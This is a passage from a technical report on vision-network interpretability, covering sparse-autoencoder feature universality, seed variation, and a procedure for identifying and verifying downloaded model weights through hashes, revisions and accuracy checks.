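A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate such mixtures. It approximates a layer's activations *x* as

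*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *f_i*(*x*) *d_i*

where *b* is a fixed starting point, each *d_i* is a direction, meaning a particular combination of units, and *f_i*(*x*) is how strongly that feature is present. There are usually more features than units. Training rewards an accurate approximation but also keeps most of the *f_i* at zero, either with a penalty or with a limit on how many can be active. Suppose a car activates only unit A, a cat activates only unit B, and a dog activates both equally. If both units are equally active, the autoencoder will tend to report one dog instead of a car and a cat, because that uses fewer features.

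Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers of the network from the Circuits studies. The known curve detectors in mixed3b leave gaps at some orientations. When Gorton showed drawn curves to the network, some of the autoencoder's features responded at the missing angles. Unit 359, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, split into two single-curve features and one that still responded to both. With a stronger penalty, the double feature became weaker and the single ones stronger, so the double feature may have been left over from an incomplete separation.

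This matters for universality because a researcher who looks only at single units could wrongly conclude that another network lacks a curve detector at some angle. Gorton studied only one network, though, and calls the work a "very early report" that gives examples instead of a systematic test. The original analysis covered only one branch of mixed3b. In a later experiment on the whole layer, even the features most concentrated in that branch had about a fifth of their positive weight elsewhere, so the first autoencoder probably missed part of some features.

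Gorton also found that Lucent's PyTorch port of InceptionV1 slightly changed the local response normalization, which significantly altered the network's behaviour. Gorton corrected the error before training the autoencoders. Anyone who used the uncorrected port to check a Circuits finding, or to compare InceptionV1 with another network, was studying a slightly different network from the original.

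To compare networks directly, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one autoencoder on the last layers of three transformers: DINOv2, a successor to DINO; SigLIP, which learned to match images with text; and an ordinary ImageNet classifier. At each training step, the autoencoder converted one network's activations into 6,144 feature strengths, then used them to reconstruct the activations of all three. Each feature is therefore numbered the same in every network.

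They first measured how evenly each feature was active across the networks. If *p_i* is the share of a feature's activity that occurs in network *i*, the score is

−Σ *p_i* log *p_i* / log 3

The score is 1 if the feature is active equally often in all three networks and 0 if it is active in only one. More than 1,000 features had scores near 1. Another group had scores around 0.6, close to the 0.63 that a feature gets if it is active equally often in two networks and inactive in the third.

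A feature can be active equally often in three networks but on different parts of the images, so Thasarathan and colleagues also counted how often it was active in all three at the same place. For roughly the first 100 features, this happened 50 to 80% of the time. Overall, the figure was 27% for DINOv2, 33% for the classifier and 34% for SigLIP. By this stricter measure, the networks share a core of features, and agreement declines gradually across the rest.

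Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important features are also the most universal, because features that were more often active in all three networks at once also contributed more to the reconstruction. The correlation was 0.89 for features with over 1,000 such joint activations. Part of this correlation probably follows from how they define importance, which they measure using a feature's average strength. Features that are active more often tend to have a higher average strength, and they also have more chances to be active in all three networks.

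### Variation from the autoencoder's seed

A sparse autoencoder also starts from random weights, so its own seed can change the features it finds even when the network under study stays the same. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) measures this effect in DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li trained five autoencoders from different seeds for each combination of network, layer and number of features.

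Li sampled 128 features from each autoencoder and paired each one with a feature in every other autoencoder, choosing the pairs so that their directions agreed as closely as possible overall. He then removed each feature from the layer, ran the rest of the network, and recorded the change δ in the output. He did the same for its partner to get a change δ′. The error is

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

summed over 500 images that he had not used to train the autoencoders. A pair passed if ε was at most 0.25. A partner whose removal has the same effect at half the strength just passes.

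| Network and layer | Features in the autoencoder | Pairs that passed | Features that passed with all four partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 58% |

In one control, Li matched features to an autoencoder whose directions stayed random, and none of 3,200 pairs passed in any of the three settings. In another, he shuffled the partners among the trained features, and none of 4,608 pairs passed. The matches are therefore real, but in two of the three settings most features had no partner that did the same thing.

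The number of features in the autoencoder, which the researcher chooses, seems to greatly affect how reproducible the features appear. Li developed the test on layer 11 of DINOv2 with 6,144 features, where 41% of pairs passed. With half as many features on the same layer, 70% passed.

Similar directions alone don't guarantee a similar effect. At the layer itself, the error between two features' contributions is

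1 + *q*² − 2*qc*ρ

where *c* is the cosine of the angle between their directions, ρ measures how closely their strengths agree across the image patches, and *q* is the ratio of their overall strengths. If two features have identical directions and equal overall strength but ρ is only 0.5, the error is 1, four times the limit.

Li used this formula to predict which pairs would pass without running the rest of the network. It was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. He added this analysis after seeing the main results, but the formula worked almost as well on a second sample of features. Researchers can therefore screen matches with less computation and save the full test for the features they care about most.

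Reproducing an analysis on the same weights can therefore give a different list of features even if neither group made a mistake. Gorton's new curve detectors haven't been tested this way, and Li did not study any of the ImageNet classifiers. A group could train several autoencoders on mixed3b from different seeds and check which curve orientations each one covers. The group would not need to match features across the autoencoders, because the drawn curves already show what each feature detects.

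The random seed also complicates one of Thasarathan and colleagues' results. They compared the shared autoencoder with ordinary ones trained on each network separately, and counted a feature as matched if the cosine similarity between its directions in the two autoencoders was above 0.5. The match rate was 23% for SigLIP, 26% for DINOv2 and 38% for the classifier. They take this as a sign that joint training finds features that separate training misses. But two ordinary autoencoders trained on the same network from different seeds would also have many unmatched features, and the result means little unless we know how many.

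The same problem affects any comparison of two networks through separate autoencoders. A group could train three autoencoders on each network and compare their features' activations on the same images. This gives six pairs of autoencoders trained on the same network and nine pairs trained on different networks. The group can attribute differences in features to the networks only if the features agree less between networks than within them.

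### Whether agreement comes from the training images

Most of the networks in these comparisons were trained on the same photographs. For the ImageNet categories in *Rosetta Neurons*, the generator and four of the five other networks were trained on ImageNet; the fifth was CLIP. For the category "tench", a kind of fish, the shared concepts included a person's head, hand and shirt, presumably because many of the photographs show anglers holding their catch. Networks trained on underwater photographs of tench would not be expected to learn this combination.

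Shared augmentation can have a similar effect. If several networks have matching detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, that may be because their trainers all mirrored the photographs at random.

The Places365 networks are evidence that curve and high-low frequency detectors don't depend on ImageNet's images or categories. DINOv2 and SigLIP learned from much larger collections than ImageNet, yet share features with an ImageNet classifier. However, Thasarathan and colleagues trained and tested their autoencoder on ImageNet photographs, so it could find only features that occur in them. All of these collections also consist largely of pictures people chose to take, which tend to have a sharp object in front of a blurred background, and high-low frequency detectors are useful for such pictures.

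A group could separate the influence of the images from that of the architecture by training two architectures on each of two very different collections, such as ordinary photographs and satellite images, with several seeds for each combination. If networks with different architectures learn similar features from the same collection, but networks with the same architecture learn different features from different collections, the images are the main cause of the similarity. Kondapaneni and colleagues' bird classifiers became less alike when one was also trained on photographs of cars, which suggests that this is the case. Universality would then still be useful to researchers, but as a claim about networks trained on similar images.

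### Similar appearance and similar role

Two units can look alike in pictures, or have highly correlated activations, without having the same function. In one example from *Rosetta Neurons*, matched units in a generator and a DINO network responded where a dog's tongue would normally be, even though no tongue was visible. Both units respond to something about the surroundings, so "tongue detector" would be the wrong name for them.

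Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues edited images as well as measuring correlations. They lowered the target activation of a shared unit in the generator, then searched for random inputs that produced the new activation. This emptied a glass of beer in one picture and removed food from a plate in another. The edits show that the generator's unit is closely tied to the object, but they don't show that the matching unit in a classifier affects the classifier's decisions.

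Li's test comes closer to comparing what features do. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs that matched well in both direction and response failed the test, so a good match on both can still be misleading. Li compared features within one network, where the outputs are directly comparable. Different ImageNet classifiers have different layers but predict the same 1,000 categories, so a group could adapt the test to them. The group would switch off the curve detectors in InceptionV1 and in VGG-16, record how much each category's score changes on the same photographs, and calculate how well the two sets of changes agree. As a baseline, it would switch off equally active units chosen at random. If removing the curve detectors lowers the scores for the same categories in both networks, they probably play a similar role.

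A feature that fails all these tests may still be real. Thasarathan and colleagues found features that were active only in DINOv2, including some for lines that converge towards a vanishing point and others for tilted views. If these features reappear when the autoencoder is retrained, the findings are correct for DINOv2, whether or not the other two networks have the same features. They may also explain why DINOv2 is better at some tasks. Likewise, unit 447 of InceptionV1's module 4c would still detect cars if no other network had such a unit.

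## Recording and verifying which weights were studied

A finding that holds for only one network is still worth having if other researchers can get the same network. Reproducing a study requires its original data, which includes the weights when the study interprets a downloaded classifier. A paper that mentions only "a pretrained ResNet-50" therefore doesn't fully specify its data.

### Torchvision's weight entries

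Torchvision now has a separate entry for each set of weights. PyTorch's developers introduced these entries because the old `pretrained` switch allowed only one set per architecture. Users also had to write the preprocessing themselves and look up the category names, accuracy and training recipe elsewhere. The entry `ResNet50_Weights.IMAGENET1K_V1`, for example, contains or links to all of this. It provides the preprocessing as a function, `weights.transforms()`, so someone who switches from V1 to V2 gets the right image size by calling it again. The developers warn that small differences in cropping or in the interpolation used for resizing can make a network much less accurate.

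A paper that gives the full name of the entry identifies the weights, the preprocessing and the published recipe, but not the code that runs the network. The command `torch.hub.load("pytorch/vision", "resnet50")` downloads that code from GitHub. Unless the user specifies a version, as in `pytorch/vision:0.10`, PyTorch fetches the current main branch and then normally reuses that copy. Two people who first run the command a year apart may therefore run the same weights through different code.

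PyTorch guarantees that a file containing only weights will still load in newer versions, but warns that a whole saved model may not behave as it used to. Researchers who archive a network should therefore save the weights in a separate file and keep a copy of the code that defines the network.

### What a file hash shows

A hash is a short code calculated from a file, like the SHA1 in a Caffe release. PyTorch uses SHA-256, a 256-bit hash usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same SHA-256. If two groups calculate the same SHA-256, they can be confident that they have the same file.

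By convention, PyTorch's file names contain at least the first eight hexadecimal digits of the file's SHA-256 hash, as in resnet18-5c106cde.pth. Eight digits have about 4.3 billion possible values, so a damaged file has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of passing the check. This protects well enough against accidents, but not against someone who wants to pass off altered weights. That person could add meaningless bytes to the end of the file and keep changing them until the first eight digits match. This takes about 4.3 billion attempts on average, or about seven minutes at ten million attempts per second.

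Eight digits are also too few to identify a file uniquely. Hugging Face, the largest public model collection, held 124,427 packages in early 2023, according to *PTMTorrent*, a dataset of model packages by Jiang, Synovic and colleagues. If each package contained one file of weights, about two pairs of unrelated files would be expected to share their first eight digits. A paper should therefore print all 64 digits.

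PyTorch's download function doesn't check the hash unless the calling program requests it. Even then, it checks only new downloads, not files already on the computer. It also skips the check, without warning, if the program saves the file under a name that doesn't contain a hash. Researchers should therefore calculate the hash themselves from the file they used.

Two files with different hashes can still contain the same weights. A comment in Debian's *hub.py*, a copy of PyTorch's download code, refers to resnet18-bfd8deac.pth. The hash in that name differs from the one in resnet18-5c106cde.pth, so they can't be the same file. But readers can't tell from the names whether the weights differ, because saving the same weights in a newer file format also changes the hash.

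Even files with different weights can compute the same thing. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, convert trained networks into a form that is easier to explain. One of their steps gives the first layer six colour channels instead of three. The extra channels hold the negatives of the standardized red, green and blue values. If a weight *w* originally multiplied a value *s*, the new layer uses *w*/2 for *s* and −*w*/2 for −*s*, and the result is

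(*w*/2)*s* + (−*w*/2)(−*s*) = *ws*

The first layer now has twice as many weights, but the network's activations are unchanged. Researchers have to compare activations to find out whether two files with different hashes contain equivalent networks.

A matching hash also does not show that a file is described correctly. Montes and colleagues found that the ONNX collection listed SqueezeNet 1.1 as version 1.0, so anyone who downloaded that file could have confirmed its hash and still had the wrong network.

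### Revisions and signatures on model hubs

Each model on Hugging Face is stored in a repository, a folder with a recorded history, and its owner can replace the weights at any time. Each change creates a new revision, identified by a code called a commit hash. Users who give this code when downloading get the files from that revision. If they give only the model's name, they may get a newer version.

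Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Artifacts and Security Risks in the Pre-trained Model* *Supply Chain*, compared eight such collections, or hubs. They sorted them by who may contribute:

| Type | Who may contribute | Hubs (number of models) |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone | Hugging Face (60,904) |
| Gated | Anyone, after staff review | TensorFlow Hub (1,273), Model Zoo (1,211), PyTorch Hub (48), ONNX Model Zoo (11), Modelhub (6) |
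| Commercial | Only the company's own staff | NVIDIA NGC (450), MATLAB Model Hub (60) |

Gated and commercial hubs are expected to be safer from malicious changes because fewer people can upload files. Staff review doesn't prevent honest mistakes, though. The ONNX Model Zoo, a gated hub, distributed a mislabelled SqueezeNet.

Hugging Face lets contributors sign their revisions. To sign something, a person combines its hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. A signature protects against an intruder who replaces both the weights and the hash listed next to them. The new hash would match the new file, but the intruder couldn't produce the original contributor's signature. Developers can also sign a file of weights directly. A signature shows who vouched for the file, but not that they described the training correctly.

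Signing was optional on Hugging Face when Jiang and colleagues examined it. They also report that many open hubs don't check whether a downloaded file is the one the contributor uploaded, so an employee with server access could alter the weights. It is unclear what they mean by "many", since Hugging Face was the only open hub they found. A few accounts could each change hundreds of models, so one stolen password could affect many studies.

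Jiang and colleagues also tried to check the accuracy that contributors reported on Hugging Face. Only 4 of 26 image classifiers and 8 of 53 object detectors came with testable claims, compared with 136 of 160 models that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Some of the models they tested, including models from large technology companies, missed their reported accuracy by more than five percentage points. Four classifiers are too few to estimate how often the reported figures are wrong. For interpretability, it matters more that the other 22 had no figure a researcher could use to check that the network had loaded correctly.

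### Model cards

A model card describes a model and is usually the readme in its repository. Cards vary a lot between hubs. For *PTMTorrent*, Jiang and colleagues collected 15,913 packages from five hubs and recorded the address, owner and latest commit hash of each. They had to make the architecture and training data optional in their format because the hubs don't provide them consistently. ONNX Model Zoo, for example, gives its details in free text, which a program can't easily read.

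Lucid's *ResNet-50* is a fairly good card for a port. This Lucid is a deep-learning framework, evidently unrelated to the visualization library from the Circuits studies. According to the card, the developers converted the weights from torchvision's IMAGENET1K_V1 and checked the port's numerical agreement with the source. The card also includes the conversion command. Readers can therefore tell that the same finding in this network and in torchvision's V1 comes from one training run.

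The card doesn't give the number of test images, the layers the developers compared, or the largest difference they accepted. Its accuracies, 76.13% and 92.862%, match torchvision's to the last digit. The developers may have measured them again or copied them from the original. Adding the command that ran the comparison and its output would supply the missing details and show where the accuracies came from.

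### What conferences require

NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, rejects submissions that don't include its checklist. For papers that contribute a model, NeurIPS accepts "release of a model checkpoint" as one way to make the results reproducible. A checkpoint lets other researchers reproduce the results with the same weights, but not replicate them by training a model independently, because it doesn't contain the training images or instructions.

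An interpretability study of someone else's network usually contributes no new model, so the part of the NeurIPS checklist on existing models matters more. NeurIPS tells authors to state which version of a model they used and, if possible, give a web address. An author could reasonably think that "ResNet-50 from torchvision" is specific enough. NeurIPS also asks everyone who ran experiments to specify all the training details, but doesn't say whether this includes the training of a downloaded network. Authors could therefore leave out what is unknown about that training. In its code policy, NeurIPS asks for training code as well as evaluation code, but authors who downloaded their network may have no training code to submit.

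The NeurIPS checklist also covers error bars, and authors should state which sources of variation these include, such as the images or the initial weights. Error bars in a study of one checkpoint can't include variation from the initial weights. NeurIPS allows authors to leave out error bars that would take too much computation. That is a fair reason not to run an experiment, but it remains uncertain whether the findings would hold for other training runs.

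Some items on other checklists help identify a network, although their purpose is broader. ACL's *Reproducibility Checklist*, from a language-processing conference, includes the number of parameters and the validation performance. An exact parameter count distinguishes some of the networks called GoogLeNet, and the accuracy distinguishes torchvision's two ResNet-50s. McGill University's *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* includes the exact number of training runs. Readers need this number to know whether the authors picked the best of several runs.

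For 2026, NeurIPS added a track for studies that test earlier work. The *Call for Reproducibility Papers* welcomes failed reproductions as well as successful ones and treats reproducibility, replicability and generalizability as separate goals. The earlier work must have appeared in 2025 or later, so a study that only replicated the Circuits findings from 2020 would not qualify. NeurIPS recommends archiving code in Software Heritage, which gives the code a permanent identifier but is meant only for source code, so authors need another permanent place for the weights.

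### A procedure for checking the weights

None of these conferences or hubs seems to require a complete check of a downloaded network. The procedure below combines hashes, accuracies and parameter counts that developers already publish. The order of the steps and the numerical limits are this report's suggestions.

1. **Fix the source, revision and full hash.** Researchers should record the address, the name of the weights, the commit hash or library version, and all 64 digits of the SHA-256 calculated from their own file. They should then compare the hash with one from the publisher or from the study they want to reproduce. This catches a file that the owner replaced after the original study. It misses a wrong label, because a file with the wrong name still has a consistent hash.

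2. **Compare the layers and the parameter count.** The comparison should include the size and stride of each kernel, the pooling steps and the normalization, because some of these have no parameters. It would have caught ONNX's mislabelled SqueezeNet, which a quick look at published figures could miss. In torchvision, both versions have about 1.2 million parameters, and their accuracies are 58.092% and 58.178%. But version 1.0 needs 0.82 billion operations per image and version 1.1 needs 0.35 billion, because their layers differ. Comparing layers misses retraining, so it can't distinguish ResNet-50 V1 from V2.

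3. **Reproduce the published accuracy with the stated preprocessing.** An accuracy of 76.130% means that the network classified 38,065 of the 50,000 validation images correctly. Everyone uses the same images, so a new test should give almost exactly the same number. PyTorch's own figures for RegNet X 32GF, another classifier, are 83.018% in one place and 83.014% in another, a difference of two images. A limit of ten images, or 0.02 percentage points, therefore seems reasonable. This check catches many preprocessing errors, such as a wrong range of pixel values, and it catches V2 weights under the name of V1. It misses a separately trained network that happens to have the same accuracy.

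4. **For a port, compare the activations with those of the source.** Researchers should run the same preprocessed images through both networks and compare every channel in every layer, as well as the final scores. This catches changes inside the network that barely affect its predictions. It misses mistakes that the source already contained, such as the smaller kernel in torchvision's googlenet, which a faithful port will copy.

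5. **Repeat the main claim on a second checkpoint.** The checkpoint must come from an independent training run, and the researchers should decide beforehand what would count as finding the same thing. This catches a claim about an architecture that is true of only one file. It misses how common the feature is, since even a success leaves open that most runs lack it.

The limit in the accuracy check has to be strict. Torchvision also offers a GoogLeNet with quantized weights, each rounded to fit in eight bits. Its accuracy is 69.826%, compared with 69.778% for the ordinary version. The difference is only 24 images, so with a limit of 0.1 points the quantized network would pass as the original. Measurements of small activations or derivatives could differ noticeably between the two. If the original researchers saved their network's answers, a stricter check is to compare the answers image by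 image, because two networks can get the same number right but make different mistakes.

For a port, researchers also need a limit on how far the activations may differ. If *a* is a channel's activation in the source and *b* its activation in the port, one suitable measure is

error = max|*a* − *b*| / max|*a*|

where each maximum covers all test images and positions. A limit of 0.0001 should leave enough room for rounding, since programs usually store these numbers to about seven significant digits. The test should run on an ordinary processor, because some graphics processors round more coarsely to save time.

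Suppose a port of torchvision's googlenet uses 0.00001 instead of 0.001 for ε, the small constant in batch normalization. In a channel with a variance of 0.1, the scaling changes by a factor of √(0.101/0.10001), or about 1.005. The resulting error of about 0.5% would rarely change the top category, but it is 50 times the limit. Comparing the layers in order also locates the mistake, because the error first appears in the layer that contains it. This kind of check would presumably have revealed the altered normalization that Gorton found in Lucent's InceptionV1.

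A unit that outputs zero for every test image passes without really being tested, so the images should include some that strongly activate the units in the study. The comparison also doesn't test the preprocessing, since both networks receive the same prepared numbers. To test preprocessing, researchers have to start from an ordinary photograph and let each program prepare it.

### A sample record for a ResNet-50 study

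Suppose a group reports that a channel in torchvision's ResNet-50 responds to dog muzzles. Its paper could include a record like the one below, which follows the procedure above and isn't an official form. The channel and the study are invented, but the details of the network are real.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Architecture | ResNet-50, torchvision's version, with the stride in the 3-by-3 convolution |
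| Weights | ResNet50_Weights.IMAGENET1K_V1 |
| Source | PyTorch's download address, date of download and torchvision version |
| Full hash | All 64 digits of the SHA-256, calculated from the group's own file |
| Parameters | 25,557,032 |
| Published accuracy | 76.130% top-1, 92.862% top-5, one central crop |
| Accuracy the group measured | Both figures, with the number of correct images |
| Preprocessing | Shorter side resized to 256 pixels with bilinear interpolation; central crop of 224; red-green-blue; divided by 255; means 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 subtracted; divided by 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225 |
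| Mode | Evaluation, so batch normalization uses its saved values |
| Known training details | 90 passes in batches of 256; step size 0.1, divided by ten every 30 passes; basic augmentation |
| Unknown training details | Anything the group could not find, such as the seed or the number of discarded runs |
| Unit | Channel 212 of layer3.5, counting from zero, measured after the block adds its shortcut and sets negative values to zero |
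| Conversion | None; for a port, the source file's hash, the test images and the largest error in each layer |
| Analysis code | Permanent identifier of the archived code and versions of the software it needs |
| Scope of the claim | This checkpoint |
| Second checkpoint | IMAGENET1K_V2, with its own hash and the result of the same test |

The entry for the unit is long because "channel 212" can be measured at several places in a ResNet block: after the last convolution, after the shortcut is added, and after negative values are set to zero. The values at these places can all differ, so a second group that measured at the wrong one could fail to reproduce a correct result, even with the right weights file.

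It's useful to list the training details that the group looked for but couldn't find, such as the seed, so that readers don't have to repeat the search.

IMAGENET1K_V2 is a convenient second checkpoint because it has the same architecture and comes from the same library, but it was trained with a different recipe as well as a different seed. If channels that respond to dog muzzles appear in both networks, the finding holds across both changes. If V2 has none, the group can't tell which change is responsible and would need another network trained with the V1 recipe.

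### Releasing many training runs

A researcher who wants to know how often a feature appears needs more than two networks. One solution is for a single group to train many copies and release them all. Sellam and colleagues did this for language models with the 25 MultiBERTs. The training would have taken about 1,800 days on one of Google's chips, but any group can now test its finding on all 25 without training anything.

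Vision researchers have trained smaller sets, such as Mehrer and colleagues' ten AlexNets. The ResNet-50s that Lunk and colleagues reused were trained with different recipes, so they can't replace a set whose models differ only in the seed.

A larger set for ResNet-50 would be easy to store. Each file is 97.8 MB, so the 59 runs needed to show that a feature appears in more than 95% of networks would take up about 5.8 GB. By comparison, *PTMTorrent* takes up about 61 TB. Jiang and colleagues estimated that commercial storage for it would cost over $1,000 a month, and used a tape archive at Purdue University instead. Storing a checkpoint from each of the 90 passes in the V1 recipe would take about 8.8 GB per run and let researchers see when a feature first appeared.

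The release should include every run that finished, not just the best ones, with its seed, accuracy and hash. The developers should also use the same training recipe for every run. If they improve the augmentation halfway through, differences between early and late runs no longer show the effect of the seed alone.

Researchers would still have to analyse every copy. In 25 copies of InceptionV1, the five layers that the Circuits researchers sorted would have 26,400 units, and sorting them by hand at three minutes each would take 1,320 hours. A group would therefore need an automatic test for its feature, such as using drawn curves to find a curve detector's preferred angle. Findings that depend on a person's impression of a picture would be much harder to check across many copies.

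The older image classifiers are affordable to retrain. At the speed in Caffe's guide, one K40 GPU could train CaffeNet in under five days. ResNet-50 takes more computation, but a well-equipped group can still train several copies. The main objection to retraining, that nobody can afford it, applies to the largest networks. Arya and colleagues note that training a large model from scratch can cost millions of dollars.

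For larger networks, fine-tuning existing weights takes less compute than training from scratch but doesn't replace independent runs. Arya and colleagues' converted networks matched the accuracy of equivalent networks trained from scratch, and reached it 4.7 times faster for DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and 9 times faster for ViT-S, a small vision transformer. Conversion is therefore attractive for building a network that is easier to explain, but the converted network can inherit features from the original, so it shows only whether a feature survives fine-tuning.

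Developers could also release many runs of a small network and only one of a large network trained with a similar recipe. Training many small networks takes much less compute than training many large ones, and comparing the small ones would show which kinds of finding change with the seed. The results might not apply to the large network, since Dravid and colleagues found that the share of units with a match in another network falls as networks grow. A group that can study only one large checkpoint can still identify it exactly and limit its claims to that checkpoint.
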